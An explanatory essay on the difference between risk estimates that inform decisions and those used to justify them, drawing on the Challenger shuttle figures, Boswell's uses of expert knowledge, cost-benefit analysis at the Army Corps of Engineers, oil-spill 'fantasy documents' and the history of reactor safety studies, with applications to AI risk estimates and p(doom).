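# AI Risk Estimates as Justification and as Decision Input

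## What is the difference between informing a decision and justifying it?

An AI risk estimate is a statement of how likely an AI system, or AI in general, is to cause some harm. Researchers, companies, campaigners and governments produce these estimates for harms ranging from a chatbot helping someone break into a computer network to human extinction. Sometimes an estimate changes a decision, as when a company postpones a product because its testers judged the danger to be higher than expected. Sometimes people decide first, on other grounds, and use the estimate to defend their choice. The two can look the same from outside because in both cases the decision agrees with the estimate. Social scientists studied the difference long before AI risk became a public issue, and one of the best-documented cases comes from spaceflight.

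### The Challenger estimates

The US space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. After a freezing night, a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers at NASA and its contractors put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

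The high figure came from a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer (the official responsible for protecting people on the ground). He found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures happened on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. With special care over parts and inspection, he thought the rate might be slightly below 1 in 100.

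The low figure dates from when NASA had to analyse the shuttle's risk because one flight was to carry the Galileo space probe, and a launch accident could have scattered the plutonium on board. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, that one study found boosters of this kind had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set that record aside in favour of "engineering judgment" and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The US Air Force complained of an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". NASA's Johnson Space Center then ran its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

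NASA argued in its defence that the failure record came from unmanned rockets, and that for a vehicle with people aboard the chance of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The philosopher Huw Price reads it the second way. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he describes 1 in 100,000 as the level of risk that NASA management aimed for. Somewhere in NASA, this target seems to have become an estimate of the actual risk.

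*An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (Feynman, 1988) describes how Ullian had to decide whether to fit the shuttle with explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling onto a city. Ullian used the failure record to estimate the danger at about 1 in 100, which was enough to justify the charges. Senior NASA officials opposed the charges, told Ullian the shuttle was too safe to need them, and put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. This is Ullian's side of the story, retold by Feynman. If it is right, the 1 in 100 estimate informed Ullian's decision, because a record of one failure in a million launches would have given Ullian no reason to fit them. It is much harder to name a failure record that would have changed the officials' minds, since their figure was not based on one.

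At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Feynman asked three engineers and a manager to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, a Mr. Lovingood, wrote that the risk could not be quantified and that reliability came from studies, checks and experience. When pressed for a figure, he put the chance of success at 100 percent, then at 100 percent "minus epsilon". Feynman asked how big epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000. If he had relied on that number to decide when to fly, he would presumably have written it down when first asked.

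The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. The decision to launch Challenger was not based on either of the famous figures. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, and it was 29°F at launch. They argued for hours about how cold would affect the boosters' rubber seals, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

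### Estimates, p(doom) and thresholds

A *risk estimate* is a stated probability, range or grade for a harmful outcome, such as "1 in 100", "between 1 and 10 percent", or the word "low" in a company's report.

Ullian could start by counting failed rockets, but AI has never destroyed the world, so an estimate of that risk has to be a *subjective probability*, which is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number. For example, somebody who gives rain a subjective probability of 25 percent should be equally willing to take either side of a bet at three to one against rain. Price argues that such estimates of AI risk differ from the shuttle engineers' numbers in degree. There were no large statistical trials of the shuttle, and risk managers routinely work with probabilities that are imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgement. Ullian's figure also relied on judgement,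 because the rate in the record was 1 in 25, and lowering it to 1 in 100 meant judging how much better the shuttle's boosters would be.

The best-known subjective probability in the AI debate is *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and became widely known in 2023. People who quote a p(doom) do not all mean the same outcome, so two figures may not be comparable.

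A *risk threshold* is a level of estimated risk above which somebody must take a stated action, such as withholding a product. Price offers commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm a company will accept, from capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. When that paper appeared, AI companies seemed to have set only capability thresholds. A risk threshold set in advance commits a company to a response if its estimate exceeds that level. Without one, the company can publish the same estimate whether it decides to release the product or wait.

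### Boswell's three uses

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), Christina Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, identifies three ways organisations use expert knowledge. Only one is to improve their performance, which is usually assumed to be the reason they want it. These categories apply easily to risk estimates, which are one kind of expert knowledge.

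In *instrumental* use, the familiar kind, an organisation draws on knowledge to choose or adjust what it does. Suppose an AI company's testers raise their estimate of the chance that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the company holds the model back until it has better filters. With a lower estimate, it would have released the model.

In *legitimising* use, an organisation gains from being seen to have the knowledge. Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, writes that policy-makers can point to the research they commissioned, the research unit they host, or the data they analyse. The findings matter less than the competence of the people who produced them. An AI company uses its estimates this way if it answers a legislator's worries by saying that it employs a risk team and publishes an assessment of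 every model, but leaves out what the assessments concluded.

In *substantiating* use, people cite findings to support a position they already hold, usually against opponents, so what the findings say does matter. A campaigner who has long wanted a halt to AI development quotes a famous scientist's p(doom) of 20 percent. A lobbyist against regulation quotes another scientist who puts it below 1 percent. If the two scientists exchanged opinions, the campaigner and the lobbyist would keep their positions and each quote the other scientist instead.

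Boswell calls legitimising and substantiating use "symbolic". A plainer name for both is *justifying use*, because people use the estimate to defend a decision or the body that made it. If Ullian's account is right, the NASA officials who answered him with 1 in 100,000 were putting that figure to substantiating use.

Boswell judges that much, and probably most, of the research that immigration policy-makers in Britain, Germany and the European Commission used had a legitimising or substantiating value for them. We can't infer the rate in AI from this, because Boswell expects symbolic use to be rarer in more technical fields and acknowledges in the 2008 article that its case, the Commission's work on immigration, made symbolic use more likely to be found.

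### Would a different number have led to a different choice?

The use of an estimate is instrumental if the person citing it would have acted differently had it been higher or lower, and justifying if they would have done the same thing anyway. Ullian would have acted differently, but the lobbyist would not have. Decision theorists make this test exact by calculating the value of information. Boswell proposes signs that an observer can look for, such as what an organisation chooses to publicise.

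Whether an estimate affects a decision depends on which other estimate it is compared with. If a regulator adopts Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, estimates of 20 percent and 1 percent are both far over it, so settling a dispute between them would not affect whether the regulator permits the system. An estimate of 1 in a billion would affect the decision because it is below the limit.

Whether a risk estimate informs a decision also depends on the choice being made. Whether explosive charges made sense on the shuttle depended on whether the chance of failure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. That difference did not obviously settle whether the shuttle should fly at all. Feynman put the chance of failure at around one percent but never called for an end to the flights. In his appendix, he compared astronauts to test pilots, who should know their risks, and asked NASA for honest figures and realistic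 schedules.

Whether an estimate is accurate is a separate matter from how people use it. Decades after Challenger, NASA's safety office in Houston recalculated the early risks with everything the programme had since learned. According to a news report quoted on the space-history site collectSPACE, the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger. On those odds NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in its first 25 flights, and it lost one. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study of the same history, likewise found that the risk hardly improved over those 25 flights, though it later fell by almost a factor of ten. So the engineers' 1 in 100 was itself too optimistic, by roughly a factor of ten. Ullian's decision rested on a poor estimate, then, and the estimate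 was still a real input to it. (It also pointed the right way, since a higher figure would only have strengthened the case for the charges.)

An accurate risk estimate can be used to justify a decision it did not inform. Suppose a company commissions a risk assessment after fixing a release date it will not move. The assessors correctly conclude that the risk is low, and the company publishes the result with the product. Customers learn that the risk is low, but they are misled about why the company released the product.

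Different people can also use the same document for different purposes. Boswell found this in the European Migration Network, which the Commission set up in 2002 to supply research for better immigration policy, though the evidence is modest, consisting of nine interviews, ten questionnaires and three observed meetings. Officials who ran the network stressed how it helped policy-making. Senior officials cared more that its studies could support policies the Commission already favoured. Most of the directorate's staff barely knew the studies existed, and one study, on the reception of asylum seekers, came out after the relevant law had taken effect. Similarly, executives who have already decided to release an AI model can show the company's risk report to critics, while a hospital may use the same report to decide whether to buy the model.

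NASA managers mostly used their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk of shuttle failure to defend what they wanted to do anyway, but the estimate could still inform the decisions of people outside NASA who believed it. Feynman thought its most serious consequence was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly, as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. A civilian could easily accept a seat at a risk of 1 in 100,000 and refuse it at 1 in 100.

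People can do all of this without lying. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure: they wanted to reassure the government and keep the money coming, or they sincerely believed it. There is good evidence that they believed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began a long study of the accident expecting to find misconduct and, as Jones recounts, concluded that the managers had made mistakes while following the rules as they understood them. Some of the worst reasoning took place among colleagues, with no outsider to deceive. When hot gas had eaten a third of the way into an O-ring, officials noted that a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep, and told one another that they had "a safety factor of three", even though the rings were never meant to erode. Boswell makes the general point that symbolic use can be a procedure people follow because it seems the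 proper thing to do, rather than a calculated act.

The term "justifying" describes the part an estimate played in a choice, and whether there is anything wrong with that use is a separate question. Sincerity also makes the use harder to detect, because a manager who honestly believed the 1 in 100,000 estimate would have honestly said that it informed the decision to fly.

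## Why do organisations want numbers they do not use?

Organisations buy a great deal of information that could not change their decisions. Paying for an estimate of this kind seems wasteful, because in decision theory information is worth buying only if some possible finding would change the choice. Sociologists and historians have offered several explanations for the practice.

### Information as a sign of competence

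In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March wrote that managers often collected information after they had decided, or asked for more before using what they had. "They ask for reports and do not read them," Feldman and March wrote, in a line quoted in *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, a summary of the paper on the management blog Eight to Late.

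Some of the reasons are mundane. People can absorb only so much information, and the staff who gather it are often not the staff who use it, so they supply more than anyone needs. Managers know that many of their decisions will look wrong in hindsight, which encourages them to try to anticipate every outcome. Organisations also collect a lot of information for monitoring. A firm records its sales and its employees' hours to notice when something goes wrong, and mostly ignores the records when nothing does.

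Monitoring can be useful even when its results rarely change a decision. Suppose a $1 million safety test has a 2 percent chance of revealing a fault, and catching that fault in time would save $100 million. The company changes nothing in 98 cases out of 100, but the test still saves $2 million on average, twice its cost. The test has no value as a guide to action if the company would ship the product whatever the result.

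People also gather surplus information to persuade others. They present it selectively to win arguments inside an organisation, their rivals respond with information of their own, and managers who know this learn to discount all of it. Information also serves as a signal, as the paper's title suggests. Outsiders can rarely tell at the time whether a decision is good, but they can see whether the person who made it commissioned studies and consulted experts. People who admire rational choice take this as a sign that the decision was made properly, even if nobody read the studies.

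Feldman and March offered reasons for a pattern other researchers had reported, but they did not measure how much of it each reason accounts for. An unread report is therefore weak evidence that somebody wanted it for show. Its owners may have had too much to read, or may have been watching for a problem that never came.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

Organisations could look competent by citing the opinion of someone experienced, so a wish to look competent doesn't explain why they so often want numbers. The historian Theodore Porter's explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), restated in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), is that experts insist on impersonal rules when other people distrust them. Personal judgement works well in a small group whose members know one another. Strangers can't check it, and suspicious strangers won't accept it, but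 they can check whether an expert followed the rules of a calculation.

On this view, heavy reliance on numbers is a sign of weakness. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's judgement. Regulators would not allow them that much discretion, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, from dictating every rule. Accountants and actuaries in Victorian England were in a stronger position. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how, despite serious scandals, they persuaded the government to rely on their skill rather than require standard accounts from insurance firms.

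Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs before anyone could authorise it. Members of Congress were eager to win projects for their own districts, and Porter describes the act as an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits", a remark repeated in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004).

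More money for dams brought stronger opponents. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and railways did not want to compete with government-built waterways. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps about its sampling methods, its freight forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend a project by appealing to its own judgement.

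The Army Corps of Engineers had its worst fight with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. The Corps built dams for flood control, the Bureau built them for irrigation, and both wanted to dam the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the project would go to one of them according to the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute went on for more than a decade. Officials concluded that only uniform methods could prevent another one, and they increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

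A project passed the legal test if its ratio of benefits to costs was above 1, and officials could raise the ratio by counting more benefits. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes a Maryland dam that the Corps had rejected. Under pressure from Congress in 1945, the Corps raised the ratio from 0.37 to 1.5 in only a few days by adding figures for better water supply, less pollution and extra power downstream. The Bureau of Reclamation was willing to credit a dam with the value of bread that bakers might make from wheat grown on the irrigated land. Supporters of one reservoir estimated how many seagulls it would attract, how many grasshoppers the gulls would eat, and how much the grain saved would be worth.

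Lohmann is a critic of cost-benefit analysis and picked vivid cases, which can't show how often officials bent the figures. The Corps was again justifying a choice when it cited low ratios to turn down projects it didn't want, but the requirement also had some effect on what got built. Congress could insist that a member's pet project go through the analysis first, and the time this took made the crudest vote-trading harder. Porter's view that accounting rules are never self-enforcing but still have some force seems about right for the Corps too.

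### Plans for disasters nobody can manage

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied organisations that had to plan for events outside anyone's experience, such as an evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents". Organisations use them to convince people that experts have the danger under control.

Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, explains that managers persuade people by likening a rare disaster to a common one. An electricity company that restores power after storms every year uses its storm plan as the blueprint for a reactor accident, which makes the accident look like a similar problem. Ignorance about the future then looks like a familiar risk, which people can call acceptable. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war set out who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available.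 Members of Congress who examined it in the early 1980s asked which survivors would be writing or reading letters.

One of these plans was tested just after midnight on 24 March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke 1989) draws on ten days of interviews and observation in Alaska that July. Alyeska, a consortium of seven oil companies that ran the Alaskan pipeline, was mainly responsible for the immediate response. Perhaps two-thirds of its 248-page plan was maps and equipment lists. The rest included scenarios for two spills, one of 4,000 barrels and one of 200,000. Alyeska covered the larger spill only because state regulators insisted, and it called a spill of that size "highly unlikely".

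For the 200,000-barrel spill, Alyeska assumed the same gentle seas and good visibility as for the small one, and an even lighter wind, 5 knots instead of 8. It also assumed that every message would get through and every agency would do its part. It then calculated that crews would recover 50 percent of the oil at sea and 15 percent from the shore, 15 percent would evaporate, and another 15 percent would disperse naturally. That left 5 percent, or 10,000 barrels, in the environment.

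When the real spill came, Alyeska's barge was due for replacement and its floating barriers were ashore, so reloading them delayed it by 10 hours. The full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant but needed nearly 500,000. By the third day the wind was blowing at 70 miles an hour, and by the end of the second week oil had coated almost 1,100 miles of shoreline. Clarke doubts that any amount of floating barrier could have contained a slick that size. Alyeska had calculated its percentages for a clean-up that probably nobody could have carried out, and Alaska's environmental regulators had approved the plan.

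Clarke doesn't think greed is an adequate explanation, because the regulators and the Coast Guard were as complacent as the oil companies. A Coast Guard vice-admiral who heard about the accident called it impossible and added, "we have the perfect system". Like NASA's managers, the people involved seem to have believed their own reassurances.

It is less clear whether such plans do harm. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents change nothing and saying that they make organisations less vigilant, and suspects the latter. There is some support for this in Alaska, where in the early 1980s Alyeska had grown so confident that it gave its full-time spill team other duties. But years without a major spill may explain that confidence better than any document. Clarke also describes disasters that realistic planning made less severe, so the criticism doesn't apply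 to all planning.

Clarke also used the term "fantasy document" in 2010 for BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan ran to nearly 600 pages and, according to a marine scientist in Grist's *The 7 dumbest things in BP's spill response plan* (2010), contained nothing on how to stop a deep-water blowout. "These documents let everybody get through the day," Clarke said. Birkland's *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) extends the idea to the reports that officials write after a disaster, often to prove that they have done something about it.

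### Which organisations, in which disputes

Clarke's organisations were unusual in that they all faced catastrophe. Boswell asks more generally what leads an organisation towards each of the three uses. She starts from the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson's distinction between *action organisations*, which people judge by their results, and *political organisations*, which people judge by what they say and decide. A fire brigade is close to the pure action type. If it keeps failing to put out fires, publishing research won't save its reputation, so its best reason for studying fires is to fight them better. A political organisation gains more from being seen to take research seriously.

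| Use of knowledge | Kind of organisation | What encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Action | The organisation recognises gaps in its own knowledge |
| Legitimising | Political | Others in the field recognise such gaps and respect expertise |
| Substantiating | Either | People disagree about policy and accept evidence as a way to settle it |

Boswell expects all three uses to become more likely when an organisation feels insecure about its survival, its resources or its right to act. Substantiating use also depends on how people think they should settle the argument. If they see it as a clash of values for voters to decide, citing a study achieves little.

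The European Commission's immigration directorate is almost a pure political organisation. National ministries carry out most immigration policy and face the press when it goes wrong, so the directorate gets little feedback on results. Several governments would also prefer it to have less power. Boswell therefore expected the directorate to want research for the authority it lends and for use in arguments, and the early history of the European Migration Network largely fits. European leaders had called for such a network, and the Commission set one up without a clear idea of what it should study. It first wanted a group of independent, well-regarded researchers, which would advertise the network's scientific credentials. The first large study, on how immigration affects Europe's societies, was so ambitious that many national contributors missed the deadline. The summary caused a row, and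 the Commission cancelled the launch.

The evidence is more mixed after about 2004. The Commission began to stress that the network should serve policy, and it timed some studies to appear before its own proposals. Both fit instrumental use, although the study on returning migrants was due months after ministers had discussed the subject. The Commission also chose topics that were too sensitive for a formal proposal, such as migrant health workers. Boswell suspects that the aim was to get governments used to discussing them. If so, commissioning the study mattered more than its contents. One senior official had come to regard the idea that researchers could supply an objective view of migration as "utter nonsense", because one side or the other would use any finding politically.

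### Influence that leaves no trace

Boswell thought it telling that few of the directorate's staff knew about the network's studies. Carol Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) gives a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. It reports interviews with 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies, who were asked whether they consciously used social science research in making decisions. Eleven percent said never and 22 percent said not consciously. Another 10 percent said yes but couldn't describe how, 50 percent described general uses, and only 7 percent could name a specific one.

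Weiss thinks the interviews show that research influences policy more than the seven percent figure suggests. Many officials said that they read research, absorbed it and later drew on it without knowing where an idea had come from. One said that "it becomes a part of your experience". Weiss calls this knowledge creep. In an earlier article, Weiss had argued that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". Conaway recommends that article to educators in *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"*.

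Weiss also argued that many policies have no moment at which somebody weighs the options and picks one. Staff in different offices take small steps, each step closes off some alternatives, and eventually there is a policy that nobody chose. The test of whether a different estimate would have led to a different choice is hard to apply to such policies, because it assumes that somebody made a choice. A risk estimate could influence what hundreds of engineers and officials worry about for ten years without changing any decision that an observer could identify.

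These are officials' own accounts, and people tend to tell a researcher that research is useful. Weiss was suspicious at first too, but found the details convincing. The same interviews contain clear examples of officials using research to justify a position. One person could evidently use research both to form a position and to justify it. This official liked to read what others had found before taking a position, but when pushing one would "scurry around and find all the articles for it".

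Weiss later saw evaluations slowly influence American schools. In a programme called DARE, police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact* describe how Weiss's team interviewed officials in 16 school districts. Some districts kept DARE because they had never expected it to prevent much drug use and valued the contact between children and police. But about eight years after the first evaluations, many had cut it back or dropped it. Anyone who had checked after two years would have concluded that the evidence made no difference. The evaluations were not the only reason for the change, because teenage drug use had also stopped looking like a crisis by then.

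Weiss's account is very hard to disprove because the influence it describes is slow and hard to trace, so it can't excuse every unread report. Weiss also found that gradual learning was far less common in the US Congress than in the civil service, and that politicians mostly used research to support positions they already held.

### When to expect justifying use

Together, these accounts suggest that people are most likely to use estimates as justification when policy is contested, when an organisation's authority is insecure, when outcomes give little feedback, and when the audience respects numbers.

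Contested policy and insecure authority often occur together, because opponents of a policy tend to attack whoever is in charge of it. The Corps needed elaborate calculations only once utilities, railways and a rival agency were challenging its right to build. But neither condition seems strictly necessary. By 1989 nearly everyone involved in Alaskan oil had become complacent, and Alyeska's plan survived mainly because no large spill had tested it.

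When feedback is weak, people can't judge an organisation by its results, so they have to judge it by its procedures. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew. If the true chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the probability of such a run was about 79 percent (0.99^24). If it was 1 in 100,000, the probability was almost 100 percent. Years of safe flights therefore provided little evidence about which figure was right. An AI company that rates the risk of catastrophe from its model as "low", and then sees no catastrophe, has learned just as little about whether the rating was right.

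People also have to take an estimate seriously. In 1968, after local opposition had defeated its first choice of site for a new London airport, the British government asked a commission to recommend one. The commission carried out the most thorough cost-benefit analysis Britain had seen. Lohmann recounts how critics ridiculed the commission for valuing a Norman church at £50,000, the church's fire-insurance value. Once the method had become a joke, the government had little difficulty ignoring the recommendation.

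Even where all four conditions hold, some people will use an estimate to decide what to do. Boswell expects insecurity to encourage instrumental use as well as the other two uses, since an organisation under threat may also need to perform better. People making practical decisions also need a realistic figure, as Louis Ullian did when he had to decide about the shuttle's explosive charges.

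## What did reactor accident probabilities do for nuclear power?

By the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) badly needed a reassuring estimate of reactor accident risk. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, environmental groups were fighting it in court, and other agencies were encroaching on its work. No commercial reactor in the country had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity, so experience couldn't show how likely one was. The AEC responded with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. It was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method that calculates the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures can combine. Most of the AEC's leaders wanted the study to show that reactors were safe, while some of its engineers wanted to find reactors' weaknesses.

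### Damage figures without odds

In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident and had the government cover part of the damage. The congressional committee in charge of atomic energy asked how bad an accident could be. Thomas Wellock, the official historian of the AEC's successor as regulator, describes the response in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory imagined a reactor that lost its cooling water just as its emergency cooling and containment building (the sealed shell around the reactor) both failed. Their report, WASH-740, estimated that this could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

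The AEC polled experts about the odds and settled on "exceedingly low", in the range of one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought it would encourage the idea that the odds could be known, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history that the regulator published. In 1950 the AEC's safety advisers, worried about the military reactors at Hanford in Washington state, had already said that odds of about one in a million would dispel their concerns. As with NASA's 1 in 100,000, people seem to have known what number they wanted before anyone could calculate it.

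Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 constantly, and a later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the congressional committee asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to improve the result. But reactors had become larger and held more radioactive material, so the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

The AEC then looked for probabilities that would put this figure in context. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, had so little operating data that it could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. If the true rate were that high, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which mixed failure data with judgement, ranged from one accident in 100 million years of reactor operation to one in 10 million billion. The lowest probability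 was 20 trillion times smaller than the one-in-500 limit. Regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the AEC didn't publish the update.

The Atomic Energy Commission had good technical reasons for not relying on the probabilities. Those reasons don't explain why it also withheld the estimated death toll, which came from much the same methods as the estimate it had published in 1957.

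For a while the AEC did not need accident probabilities, because it believed the containment building would hold in any accident. In 1966 its reviewers realised that the core of a large reactor might melt through its steel vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that nuclear experts then had to argue that a disaster was extremely improbable, rather than impossible.

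### One in 400 trillion

The AEC and the reactor manufacturers soon disagreed about one of these probabilities. Some disturbances, such as a loss of the water that feeds the steam system, require a reactor to shut itself down at once. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, asked what would happen if it didn't. Such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were called on. If the country built 1,000 reactors, it could expect about one failed shutdown a year.

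General Electric put the odds of a failed reactor shutdown at less than 1 in 400 trillion. It and the other three American reactor manufacturers argued that a failed shutdown wasn't a credible event, and designers had to guard only against credible events. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and told superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The AEC's staff put the chance of a shutdown system failing at 1 in 1,000. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

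The way a *fault tree* works helps explain how engineers can arrive at such different answers. Bell Labs developed the technique in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The analyst starts with a failure, such as "no cooling water reaches the core", and works backwards through its possible causes. If two things must both go wrong to cause the failure, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small.

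Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and here it happens once in 10,000 demands. Coincidental failures add less than one in a million (0.0009 × 0.0009), so the pumps fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the first calculation suggested. A third pump would hardly help if the mechanic made the same mistake on that one too. It would cut the chance of coincidental failure to about one in a billion, but common-cause failure would still happen once in 10,000 demands.

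Assuming that failures are independent therefore makes it easy to reach very long odds. Five independent failures at 1 in 1,000 each have a combined probability of 1 in a thousand trillion, even smaller than General Electric's figure. Epler's estimate allowed for common causes of failure, and one had already occurred at a reactor in West Germany, where a manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays.

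The dispute lasted another 15 years, but it pushed the AEC's staff to state an informal goal for the first time. Under this goal, a major accident should be no more likely than 1 in a million, and any single type of accident no more likely than 1 in 10 million. Nobody could check whether a reactor met the goal because, as Wellock points out, it would take generations of operating experience to confirm a probability of 1 in 10 million.

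### Why the AEC commissioned the study

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. A federal court then ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The AEC had left the worst accidents out of these reviews on the grounds that their odds were about 1 in 100 million, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted that claim supported by more than judgement. Like the Army engineers who built dams, the AEC turned to elaborate calculation when outsiders stopped trusting its judgement.

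In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly because an outsider would be more credible. Saul Levine, a member of the AEC's staff, ran the study day to day. Another staff member, Tom Murley, recorded in a notebook what officials hoped for. The general manager thought the study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, remembered the failed update and didn't want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had shown convincingly how likely accidents were. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said. Levine and Hanauer instead wanted a tool that could help settle technical questions, such as the one about failed shutdowns.

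Ramey gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million, and that the worst case, with 1,400 early deaths, would occur once in 10 billion years. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock describes the estimate as "more judgment than method". That September, Rasmussen told Congress that the study's report would probably be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. Meanwhile, the AEC was adding a sentence to its environmental reviews saying that the study would address the worst accidents. This is a very pure case of legitimising use, since the AEC was citing an assessment that had no results yet.

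The draft appeared in August 1974 and surprised even Rasmussen. The team had found that a reactor's core would melt about once in 17,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), nearly 60 times as often as one in a million. With 100 reactors, the country would face a 1 in 170 chance of a meltdown every year. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and little from the sudden rupture of a huge pipe, which regulators had spent years preparing for. The team still thought that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public. But a team that was simply writing what its sponsor wanted would hardly have reported a meltdown rate that high.

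The AEC's own regulatory staff reviewed the draft (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). They called it a breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the team had substantially overestimated the probability of meltdowns. They also found errors that would lead it to underestimate the risk. The team had left out very severe earthquakes without a good reason, and its treatment of common-cause failures ignored mistakes in design and manufacture. It had also stated the uncertainty of its final results without showing any calculation, and had applied results from two plants to 100.

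### The summary and the study

Congress had by now abolished the AEC, and in January 1975 its regulatory work passed to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), that October. Few people read the technical volumes, but far more read the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. It estimated an American's chance of dying in a given year at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 100,000 from air travel, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident. It also estimated that non-nuclear events such as fires, dam failures and air crashes were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, and one chart compared the risk from reactors with that from meteorites.

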